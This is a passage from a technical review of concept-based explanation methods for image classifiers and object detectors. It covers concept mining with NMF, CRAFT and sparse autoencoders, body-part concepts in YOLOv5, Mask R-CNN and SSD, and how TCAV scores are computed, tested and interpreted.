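The factorisation in the example is unique, apart from the order and scale of the vectors, because each concept appears somewhere on its own. Suppose the top-left position also contained some of the second concept, making its row $(2, 5, 1)$. The original vectors would still reproduce $A$ exactly, but so would $(2, 5, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, since the bottom-left row is half the sum of the two. The data would give no reason to prefer either pair. The same problem arises in photographs of people. A head nearly always has shoulders under it, and one deep activation pixel can cover both, so a mined "head" vector may well include some shoulder.

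K-means clustering fits the same equation but requires each row of $U$ to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each position belongs to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA), another common factorisation, allows negative numbers and requires the vectors to be perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods in a study with 157 people, who had to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. The networks classified either bird species or photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

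| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

PCA reconstructed the network's predictions best, but people found its concepts the hardest to match. The advantage of NMF over k-means is less certain because it was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and their descriptions did not agree significantly more for NMF than for k-means.

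### From crops to sub-concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. Each row of $A$ holds the activations for a rectangular crop of an image, averaged over all positions in the crop. Many networks are trained on crops, so a crop needs no filled-in background, although it still needs resizing. Because a row no longer corresponds to one position, CRAFT has to trace the entries of $U$ back to the pixels to draw a heatmap.

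CRAFT chooses images by the class the network predicts rather than their true label, so misclassified images stay in the analysis. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

A mined concept can also mix different things, because the last layers of a classifier merge whatever belongs to the same class. CRAFT separates them by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. People shown a crop preferred the resulting sub-concept to its parent about 75% of the time. In an intruder test, sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among lay participants and from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, though the increase among experts was not significant.

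To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the entries of $U$ by random factors between 0 and 1 and passes the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. A concept's score, its total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance due to that concept, alone or in combination with others.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on a bias, people's accuracy over three sessions ranged from 91% to 97% with CRAFT, 69% to 73% with ACE and 56% to 66% with no explanation. For a classifier of two kinds of fox, people did worse with CRAFT (49% to 57%) than with no explanation (59% to 62%). Mined concepts seem to help most when the network relies on something simple and visible.

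### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

ICE and CRAFT typically extract 10 to 25 concepts per class, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can extract thousands from a whole dataset. An SAE learns the same kind of product $UV$, but $V$, called a dictionary, usually has several times more rows than the layer has channels. Each row of $U$ has only a few entries above zero. A small network, the encoder, computes each row of $U$ directly from an activation pixel, and in the TopK version it keeps only the largest few entries. SAEs are trained with the same tools as other neural networks, so they scale to millions of images.

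The weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that a second run may find different concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. They then paired the vectors of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, this average was 0.54 for the TopK SAE and about 0.93 for two variants of NMF. As a first approximation, they interpret a score near 0.5 as half the concepts surviving a rerun, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that most vectors return in a distorted form.

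The NMF variants were stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 55% and 67% of the variance, compared with 90% for the TopK SAE. An archetypal SAE requires each vector to be a weighted average of real activations, and a relaxed version allows small deviations. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and still captured 89% of the variance.

Stable concepts can still be wrong. The same study includes a test where the correct concepts are known, using collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20. A good dictionary should have a separate vector for each object. On ResNet50 activations, the NMF variants detected the objects with 76% and 83% accuracy, the TopK SAE with 82%, and the archetypal SAE with 96%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

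Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected the encoder, which has to guess the entries of $U$ in one step. Their method, ConSDL, returns to the older technique of sparse coding and solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation $a$:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - uV \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j$$

The second term pushes most entries of $u$ to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts active. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero entries that remain, so ConSDL estimates them again without the penalty before updating $V$. Averaged over two vision and two language models, the vectors from different runs had a similarity of 0.84, and the concept amounts had a correlation of 0.78. These results are 2% and 13% better than those of the best SAE on each measure. The comparison did not include archetypal SAEs. The extra optimisation makes training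 slower.

Duplicate vectors can inflate such scores, so ConSDL also penalises pairs of similar vectors that are active together. Without this penalty, similarity between runs on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was higher (0.85 against 0.78), but 5,564 of the 12,288 vectors were near-duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was used. The full method found about 9,000 vectors on CLIP that recurred across runs, compared with 4,000 for a standard SAE. Some of them split a broad concept into finer ones. For example, the SAE had a vector for "beer bottle", while ConSDL had several, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass.

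All four models in that comparison were transformers, so the evidence on whether sparse dictionaries repeat well in a convolutional detector is indirect.

### Putting names to the patterns

A factorisation returns numbered vectors without names, so a person usually looks at the image regions with the highest entries in one column of $U$ and writes down what they have in common. Often they have nothing obvious in common. In a study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants recognised 46% of the concepts from ACE, 50% of those from MCD (a generalisation of ICE) and 67% of those from the study's own method, HU-MCD. HU-MCD first cuts the image with Segment Anything, a segmentation model trained on human annotations. This probably makes the concepts easier to name, but the boundaries then come from that model rather than from the network under study.

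Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the concept names before the factorisation. In their method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model proposes 25 visual attributes for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each part of an image, with a small red circle drawn on the image to mark the part being scored. These scores become the matrix $U$, which stays fixed, and the algorithm learns only $V$, so each row of $V$ has a name from the start. For a new image, the method keeps $V$ and solves for $U$ from the network's own activations, as ICE does.

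The names affect which vectors the method finds. When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn $U$ as well, removing the top concepts changed the network's predictions much less. They also argue that the network's activations determine which names are kept, since a phrase that does not fit them receives little weight. This filters out some bad names, but a large weight shows only that the activations vary with CLIP's scores. If CLIP gives whole cat faces high scores for "whiskers", the vector with that name will represent faces. The method also serves only part of the purpose of mining, because a pattern that the language model did not propose has no row in $V$.

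### Mining a person detector

In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) applied concept mining to object detectors. They knew of no earlier unsupervised analysis of networks that large. They wanted example images of body parts without paying annotators to outline them, and chose ICE because it has fewer settings than ACE and needs no segmentation. They also cited better interpretability than clustering, though the evidence for this in ICE's own study is mixed.

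The images came from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. Mikriukov and colleagues used only "person" boxes of at least 20,000 pixels, roughly 100 by 200, so that a human could make out the mined regions. This left 2,679 boxes from 1,685 images. They ran ICE at three neighbouring deep layers of a small YOLOv5 (8.cv3.c, 9.cv1.c and 10.c) and extracted ten concepts from each.

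They then looked through the 30 concepts and kept three, which they labelled "legs", "head" and "torso". Several concepts appeared in more than one layer, so they kept one version of each based on "subjective quality". For each of the three, they cut out 100 image patches where the heatmap exceeded 0.5. To make a training image, they enlarged or shrank one to five patches of the same concept by up to 10% each and pasted them onto a 640 by 480 pixel background of random noise.

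Mikriukov and colleagues used the images to fit new vectors with TCAV at ten layers each of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, mainly to measure how much repeated fits differ. They did not reuse the mined vectors because a row of $V$ belongs to the layer where ICE found it, whereas images can be passed through any layer of any network.

The three selected concepts are evidence that some patterns in YOLOv5's activations match body parts, but not that the detector represents people mainly through body parts. The other 27 concepts included an unknown mix of duplicates, patterns without a good name and perhaps things the detector relies on more. Choosing the best-looking version of each concept also favours clean, easily separated examples, and the size limit excludes small, distant people, whose legs may cover only a few activation pixels or less than one.

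Testing on YOLOv5 is also somewhat circular. ICE picked the patches because YOLOv5 responded to them in a similar way, so a linear model should easily separate them in YOLOv5's activations. Faster R-CNN and SSD provide a check because neither was used to choose the patches. In their best layers, the new vectors separated the three concepts with F1 scores of about 0.95 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). The differences between the patches are therefore also present in other detectors' activations.

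However, that separation is only between body parts. The negative examples for "legs" were heads and torsos, not objects like lamp posts or tree trunks, so a vector that responds to any tall, narrow shape could have done well.

The noise background has the advantage of removing the surroundings. In photographs, legs usually appear with pavement and heads often with sky, and a concept model could learn those instead. All three concepts have the same kind of noise behind them, so the model cannot use the noise to tell them apart. It could still use the outline of a patch, since leg patches are likely to be longer and thinner than head patches, and Grobrügge and colleagues warn that the shape of a mask can act as a cue. The detectors also learned from ordinary photographs, so their activations for a few detached legs on coloured noise may differ considerably from those for a pedestrian. Mikriukov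 and colleagues mention natural scenes as an alternative background. These would be more similar to the detectors' training images, but the legs would still have no person attached.

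## Fitting concept vectors inside an object detector

An analyst can attach the concept models used on classifiers to a detector's backbone. Mikriukov and colleagues applied TCAV's fitting procedure to detectors unchanged. But detectors usually work on larger images, which often contain several objects, and the parts of interest may be only a few pixels wide. Detectors also make predictions at several resolutions, so the analyst has more layers to choose from.

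Storage is a problem for Net2Vec because it needs a channel's values across the whole dataset to find the 0.5% threshold. For a 640 by 640 image, a layer at the middle of the three scales with 256 channels on a 40 by 40 grid produces an activation map of 409,600 numbers. At two bytes per number, one such layer's maps for COCO's 118,287 training images would fill about 97 gigabytes.

When an image shows five pedestrians, the label "contains a leg" does not show where the legs are. Net2Vec's masks mark the location but do not separate individuals, so the legs of two overlapping pedestrians form one region. In the doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) suggests training the concept model to mark centre points instead. This suits eyes better than arms or legs, which have no obvious centre.

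### Three vector shapes

Mikriukov and colleagues compared TCAV's full vector with two smaller ones, which they obtained by averaging the activations before fitting.

| Vector | Averaged over | Weights for a 256 × 40 × 40 map |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | 409,600 |
| Channel-only | positions | 256 |
| Position-only | channels | 1,600 |

A full vector can represent a spatial arrangement, such as one mixture of channels at the top of the image and another at the bottom. But its weights are tied to positions, so the concept model has to learn a concept such as legs separately at each position, often from a hundred images or fewer.

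A channel-only vector expresses which mixture of channels goes with the concept, but not where it appears. With $a_p$ for the activation pixel at position $p$ and $HW$ for the number of positions, its score without the constant term is

$$v \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_p a_p\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_p v \cdot a_p$$

The score for the image is the average of the scores at all positions, so the same 256 weights can also produce a map of the concept. The average depends on the concept's size but not its location, although Mikriukov and colleagues write that neither matters to such a vector, only the concept's presence. A leg that fills 16 of the 1,600 positions contributes about four times as much to the average as one that fills 4. Small parts can therefore have little effect on the score. Fitting on individual positions, as Net2Vec does, avoids this problem but requires masks.

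A position-only vector can represent strong activation in the lower half of the image, but it cannot show which channels are responsible. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest it for concepts such as "sky" or "ground", which each usually appear in a particular part of the image.

When Mikriukov and colleagues tested concept vectors on heads, legs and torsos placed on noise, position-only vectors did badly. At the sixth of ten layers tested in SSD, the F1 score was 0.96 for channel-only vectors, 0.89 for full ones and 0.42 for position-only ones. At the ninth layer of Faster R-CNN, the scores were 0.95, 0.87 and 0.52. If each of the three concepts supplied a third of the test images, answering "yes" every time would score 0.5. The test probably understates what position can contribute, since a head placed on noise has no body below it. Full vectors were slightly ahead on textures in a ResNet50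 classifier, but Mikriukov and colleagues recommend channel-only vectors as the default, partly because these vary less between repeated fits.

### Adapting Net2Vec to Mask R-CNN

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) appears to be the first concept analysis of a large detector. Schwalbe looked for the concepts of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in Mask R-CNN, AlexNet and VGG16, using pixel masks and one weight per channel, as in Net2Vec.

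The original Net2Vec was a poor starting point because its average IoU for object parts was below 0.05, a result Schwalbe confirmed. A mask that marks every pixel as positive can do as well, since its IoU is 0.04 for a part that covers 4% of the image. Such a score is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the part.

The first change was to drop the activation threshold, so that the concept model receives the activations themselves. This removed the memory problem and made no noticeable difference to accuracy. The second was to replace the weighted loss, whose weights require a pass over all the masks beforehand, with a Dice loss:

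$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_p M_p L_p}{\sum_p M_p + \sum_p L_p}$$

$M_p$ is the predicted value at pixel $p$, and $L_p$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a head covers 500 of them. An empty mask has a loss of 1, and a mask that covers everything has a loss of 0.90. A mask that finds half the head and nothing else has a loss of 0.33. Background pixels that the mask correctly leaves empty do not appear in the formula, so a large background cannot lower the loss for a missed head, and the loss needs no weights to balance head and background pixels.

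Schwalbe also changed how the weights are fitted, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. She cut the batch size from 64 images to 8, raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and found that five passes through the data were enough. She chose these settings through comparisons on the Broden dataset with AlexNet and VGG16, where they clearly outperformed the original. Net2Vec's low scores for parts were thus largely due to the fitting, and trusting them would have led to the wrong conclusion that the networks barely represented body parts.

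Training with the Dice loss produces outputs that are poor estimates of probability. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, wanted to use the outputs as degrees of truth in logical rules, so they went back to ordinary cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the usual cut-off of 0.5 is too high for small parts, so the analyst has to tune it on separate images.

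COCO lacks the masks needed for training, but it marks people's joints and facial features as points, called keypoints. Schwalbe made masks from these by drawing lines between them for arms and legs and placing dots for eyes, using wrists for hands and ankles for feet. The lines and dots had a width of 2.5% of the person's height, or of the image height if the person's height was unknown.

These masks are crude. For a person 200 pixels tall, the mask shows the leg as a line 5 pixels wide. If the real leg is 15 pixels wide, a concept model that outlined it perfectly would have an IoU of only about one third. The scores are therefore useful for comparing layers, but they are a poor measure of how precisely a layer locates a leg.

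On these masks, the concept models worked well in all three networks, except for hands and feet in the two classifiers. Mask R-CNN scored clearly higher than both classifiers, and Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require larger networks. But Mask R-CNN also received larger images (400 by 400 pixels instead of 224 by 224) and had been trained on COCO to find people, whereas the other two had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its higher scores could therefore be due to network size, image size or training.

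The vectors for different body parts were related in plausible ways. No two pointed in opposing directions, "hand" was close to "arm", "foot" was close to "leg", and "eye" differed most from the rest. The masks partly explain this, because the dot marking a hand sits on the end of the line marking an arm.

### Choosing a layer and a branch

To choose a layer, researchers usually fit the concept at several layers and compare the results on held-out images. Body parts generally fit best in later layers. Schwalbe's thesis reports this for DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The IoU rose from 0.12 in an early layer to 0.42 in a late one for legs, and from 0.10 to 0.35 for eyes.

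One reason is that each position depends on only a limited part of the image. In a small traffic-sign classifier, a position in the third convolutional layer depended on at most 18 by 18 pixels, and mostly on fewer. The digits on the signs were about 12 pixels wide and 18 high, and no single activation pixel was enough to tell a 3 from a 5. The area that noticeably influences a position is also smaller than the theoretical area and grows more slowly with depth. A second reason is that a leg is a combination of simpler patterns, which the earlier layers have to compute first.

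An analyst can compensate with a larger filter in the concept model. For the traffic signs, a filter four positions high and three wide solved the problem. But the filter has to match the concept's size, which varies widely in street scenes, and vectors from filters of different shapes are not comparable. Schwalbe tried larger filters for body parts in AlexNet and VGG16, and they helped a little but rarely changed which layer was best.

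The thesis also reports the best layer for each part in two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using cross-entropy. Blocks are groups of layers in the backbone, counted from the input. Mask R-CNN's backbone has four blocks, and the tests covered six blocks in EfficientDet.

| Part | Mask R-CNN: best block | IoU at cut-off 0.5 | IoU at tuned cut-off | EfficientDet: best block | IoU at cut-off 0.5 | IoU at tuned cut-off |
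|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Leg | 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Arm | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The results for these two detectors give little support to Schwalbe's conclusion, drawn from a wider set of experiments, that small parts tend to be best represented earlier than large ones. In both detectors, eyes and legs share a best block, as do wrists and arms. Only the ankle in EfficientDet has an earlier best block than the leg. Even where the pattern holds, it may reflect the finer grid of the earlier layers, which makes a small dot easier to hit.

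Concept vectors sometimes score highest before the last layer. In SSD, the F1 score of Mikriukov and colleagues' channel-only vectors rose from 0.67 at the first layer tested to 0.96 at the sixth, then stayed between 0.85 and 0.90. SSD's final maps are very coarse, which may explain the drop. In Faster R-CNN, the score rose from 0.53 to its peak at the ninth of ten layers. Mikriukov and colleagues did not test the shallowest layers, because those mostly respond to colours and textures.

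Convolution does not treat a pattern the same way at every size, so detectors need additional ways to handle near and distant objects. One way, as *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) notes, is to attach classifiers at different depths. The box for a distant pedestrian may then come from a branch with a fine grid, and the box for a nearby pedestrian from a branch with a coarse grid. Each branch has its own activations, so the analyst has to fit a separate concept vector in each.

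Which branch to use depends on the question. To find out whether the detector represents legs anywhere, the analyst can take the layer with the best held-out score. To explain a particular box, the layer must also lie on the path to that box. SSD predicts some boxes from an intermediate map, so a later map cannot affect those boxes, however well it represents legs. In detectors with a neck that passes deep features back to the finer grids, a late backbone layer can influence every branch. Body parts also scored best in late backbone layers in Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, even though the tests included the layers that mix scales.

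Masks from different branches have different resolutions, so they must be resized before they can be compared. Schwalbe and colleagues either enlarge the coarse masks by interpolation or shrink the fine ones by keeping the highest value in each block of pixels. An enlarged mask can extend past the edge of a person and wrongly mark the pavement as a body part.

*CE-FAM* (2025) avoids choosing a layer by averaging each layer's activations over positions and joining the results into one vector. The vector can then represent a concept using both simple and complex features, but a good score for it does not by itself show which layer encodes the concept.

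### Testing whether a person's size matters

A vector for "leg" is more useful if it works for people at any distance. A detector that represented the legs of nearby and distant pedestrians in unrelated ways might be less reliable for one group. To test whether a vector works across distances, Schwalbe sorted the people in COCO by how tall they appear in the image.

COCO does not give people's heights, so Schwalbe estimated them from the distances between keypoints and standard body proportions. A shin pointing towards the camera looks too short, so when several distances were available, the largest estimate counted. The method worked for about 46% of the annotated people. It produced three usable categories, with heights relative to the side of the square image:

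- far: 0.20 to 0.38
- middle: 0.38 to 0.71
- close: 0.71 to 1.33 (people above 1 extend beyond the frame)

In the first test, Schwalbe fitted vectors in all three networks on people of all sizes and measured their IoU separately for each size category. The scores differed between categories, but no more than Schwalbe expected given how IoU penalises errors on small objects.

That penalty is large. If a predicted square of 32 by 32 pixels is 4 pixels too far to the right, its IoU with the true square is 0.78. For a square of 8 by 8 pixels, the same error gives 0.33. Distant people should therefore score lower even if the network represents them equally well. But they should also score lower if the network represents them worse, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases without an estimate of how large the penalty should be. The test found no bias, but this does not show that there is none.

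For the second test, Schwalbe fitted a separate vector for each size category, but only in AlexNet and VGG16. If the networks represented small and large legs differently, a vector fitted only on distant people should find distant legs better than the all-sizes vector does. It did not, and the specialised vectors were sometimes worse. In the best layers, their cosine similarity to the all-sizes vector was above 0.7, and the "far" vector differed from it most.

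The result on held-out images is good evidence that the sizes share at least part of their representation. The cosine similarity is less convincing than it looks, because the all-sizes vector was fitted partly on the same people as each specialised one. Suppose it is the average of three specialised vectors of length 1, and that each pair of these has cosine similarity $c$. Its similarity to each of them is then

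$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2c}{3}}$$

This is already 0.58 if the three vectors are perpendicular, and it reaches 0.7 when $c$ is only about 0.24. Comparing the specialised vectors with each other is a better test. Schwalbe's thesis does this and finds that "far" and "close" are consistently the least alike, though it still describes their similarity as high. The similarity between two vectors fitted on different people of the same size would also be a useful baseline, since those vectors would not be identical either.

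The approximate masks can bias the result in either direction. A 3-pixel keypoint error matters much more for a person 80 pixels tall than for one 300 pixels tall, so noisy labels alone could make the "far" vector deviate. However, the test leaves out everybody shorter than a fifth of the image side, which is 128 pixels in a 640-pixel image. A detector in a car has to find many pedestrians smaller than that, and a difference in representation might well appear first for them.

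Schwalbe concludes that the representation of body parts is "mostly size invariant" in all three networks. For AlexNet and VGG16, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that, within this range of sizes, a single direction detects a body part about as well as a specialised direction does. For Mask R-CNN, the only detector in the study, the conclusion is based on the first test alone.

A layer with a shared direction can still encode object size. *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) used a linear model to predict how much of the image an object's box fills. For photographs of albatrosses, the activations of a late layer of Inception-v3 explained 84% of the variance on held-out images. With random network weights or shuffled labels, the same layer explained none. Size remained predictable until just before the final class scores.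 Results were similar for race cars and kites, and for a ResNet50.

The two findings are compatible, because a layer can represent "leg" along one direction and "large" along another. A detector has to keep information about size because it must output the width and height of each box. There is also some evidence that classifiers rely on features that respond across sizes. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports many such channels in the network's middle blocks, and removing them disproportionately impaired recognition of enlarged or shrunken objects. The study calls this evidence tentative.

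A cleaner test would show the detector the same person at several sizes, with the same pose, clothing and labels. Until someone has done this, the practical course is to fit one vector on people of all sizes and report its accuracy for each size, including the smallest people the detector is supposed to find.

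## Measuring how a concept affects a class score or a detected box

Concept attribution measures how much, and in which direction, one output score changes when the activations move slightly along the concept vector. It is needed because a vector can find legs at every distance even if the network's output does not depend on legs.

### From a gradient to a TCAV score

In a classifier, let $h_k(a)$ be the score for class $k$ that the later layers compute from the activations $a$ of the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the score before the network converts it to a probability. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. For a concept vector $v$ of length 1, the attribution for image $x$ is the dot product of the two:

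$$S_k(x) = v \cdot \nabla h_k(a(x)) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}$$

If the attribution of "striped" for a zebra photograph is 3, a step of 0.01 along $v$ raises the zebra score by about 0.03. The step changes the activations directly, so they may take values no photograph would produce.

The TCAV score summarises a whole class. It is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which the attribution is positive:

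$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for nearly every image, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues found high scores for "red" in fire engines and "striped" in zebras, but also for "female" in the class "apron", although the network had no label for gender. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 scored fairly high for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause.

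Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture. All four still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the cab picture a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions in training, and so did the TCAV score of the picture. Fifty people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption was more important, and they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

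A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" means that a small step along the vector raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra photographs. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the score, or that the network would miss 80% of zebras without them. The TCAV score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect. A concept that raises the class score very slightly in every image gets 1.0, while one that raises it strongly in 80 images and lowers it slightly in 20 gets 0.8. A concept that the later layers do not use has an attribution of zero in every image. Because only positive attributions count, its TCAV score is 0, the same as for a concept that always lowers the class score.

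The choice of layer also affects how to interpret a TCAV score. At the end of a ResNet50, only averaging and one linear layer remain, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a concept's weight is then the same for every image. The TCAV score can therefore only be 0 or 1, so a perfect score there is not evidence of consistency across images.

### Testing the score against chance

A vector fitted to random photographs also has a TCAV score, which is 0.5 on average because a random direction is as likely to raise the class score as to lower it. Kim and colleagues therefore fit a vector for each concept many times, typically 500, using a different batch of random photographs for comparison each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some vectors for "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the concept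 failed this test.

A concept can pass the test even when its effect is negligible. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and easily passes. The runs also share the same concept images, so the test cannot detect a flaw in those images, such as every "striped" one being a close-up of fabric. Kim and colleagues halve the significance level to allow for two hypotheses, but an analyst who tries ten concepts at ten layers is running 100 tests and needs a stricter correction.

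### Replacing hard votes with soft ones

Two runs of the same analysis can give scores different enough to change the conclusion about a concept. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. The variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random photographs, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose attribution is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector flips the sign and so changes whether the image counts toward the score. They advise splitting the photographs among several runs and averaging the scores.

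Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the opposite: fit one vector on all the images and soften the votes. For a class with $m$ images, their score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\kappa = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_k(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation that image $i$'s attribution would have if the analyst refitted the vector on new examples. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau_i = 0.1$, an attribution of 0.3 counts as 0.999 of a vote, almost the same as the original vote of 1. Attributions of 0.02 and −0.02 count as 0.58 and 0.42, instead of the original 1 and 0.

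With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the estimated probability that the image's true attribution is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior reason to favour either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ separate runs, and its variance is no larger. A very large $\kappa$ restores the original TCAV score.

The choice involves a trade-off, which is clearest for a single image and a concept with no effect. Under the normal model, the original vote has a variance of 0.25, and averaging five runs reduces it to 0.05. The soft vote has a variance of 0.032 with $\kappa = 1/2$, the value that matches five runs, and 0.083 with $\kappa = 1$. The version with the clearest meaning, $\kappa = 1$, therefore has a higher variance than the five-run average. More example images would not reduce any of these four variances, because the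 estimated sign of a zero effect is equally likely to be positive or negative however small the noise, and dividing by $\tau_i$ scales the noise back up.

Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on a bird classifier, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 refits per setting. The soft score with $\kappa = 1/2$ varied least and the original TCAV score most, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The choice of reference vector could matter much more. They computed one vector by comparing all birds with an attribute to all birds without it, and another by making the comparison within each species and then averaging. For some combinations of attribute and species, the share of images with a positive attribution differed considerably between the two vectors. The soft score allows for noise in the vector, but it cannot correct a vector that points partly towards a species instead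 of an attribute.

### How the fitted direction can decide the sign

The two-channel layer from the discussion of fitting illustrates the problem. Its activations are $a_1 = 2c + d$ and $a_2 = d$, where $c$ is the concept and $d$ the background. Scaled to length 1, the classifier direction is $(0.71, -0.71)$ and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. For three possible class scores, the table compares the attributions from these two directions with the concept's true effect.

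| Class score | True change when the concept appears | Attribution, classifier direction | Attribution, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| $a_1 + a_2$ | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1 + 2a_2$ | +2 | −0.71 | 1 |

The first row quantifies the error described earlier. The score $a_1 + a_2$ has the gradient $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the classifier direction, so the attribution is zero even though the concept adds 2 to the score. For $a_1 + 2a_2$, the two directions give attributions with opposite signs. Both directions come from the same six images.

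The difference of means is right in all three rows because the examples are balanced. With the unbalanced collection described earlier, its direction before scaling is $(2.5, 0.5)$, and its attribution for $a_2$ is about 0.20. Both methods then show an effect that does not exist, positive for the difference of means and negative for the other method. The fitting method can therefore determine whether a concept appears to help or hurt a class.

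Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks with their computer-generated birds. In each of ten classes, one part such as the beak or wing was fixed and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the fixed part. At the last convolutional layer, they measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, a distance of at most 0.5. The pattern-based vector, a difference of means, reached this maximum in all three networks, while vectors from linear classifiers reached it only in ResNet18.

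This measure is lenient because it rates a score of 0 as highly as a score of 1. An SVM vector could get a perfect result even if it wrongly indicated that wings count against their own class, and in some VGG-16 examples the SVM vector did give "wing" a negative attribution. The perfect result for ResNet18 is probably also less informative than it looks, because almost everything after its last convolutional layer is linear, which pushes any vector's TCAV score towards 0 or 1. The VGG-16 result is more convincing because three further layers follow and the attributions can vary between images.

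### Attributing the score of one box

A detector has no single "person" score for an image, so Mikriukov and colleagues start the gradient from the score of the relevant class for one box. If $s_{b,k}$ is the score of class $k$ for box $b$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{attr}(b, k) = v \cdot \nabla_a\, s_{b,k}(a(x))$$

The concept vector is the same for every box, but the gradient differs, so "leg" can raise the score of one pedestrian and lower that of another in the same image. The share of "person" boxes with a positive attribution is the detector's equivalent of a TCAV score.

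For a channel-only vector, Mikriukov and colleagues average the gradient over positions, just as they average the activations. The averaged gradient corresponds to adding the concept at every position at once, including the sky and the road. To measure the effect of the concept "legs" for one pedestrian, an analyst could average only over the positions inside that person's box.

The size of an attribution is harder to compare between boxes than its sign. Many detectors compute a score $p$ with the sigmoid function, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. This slope is about 0.15 for a box with a score of 0.18 and 0.05 for a box with a score of 0.95. Even if a concept affected both boxes equally before the sigmoid, its attribution would be about three times as large for the box with the lower score. Computing attributions from the logit, the sigmoid's input, avoids this problem.

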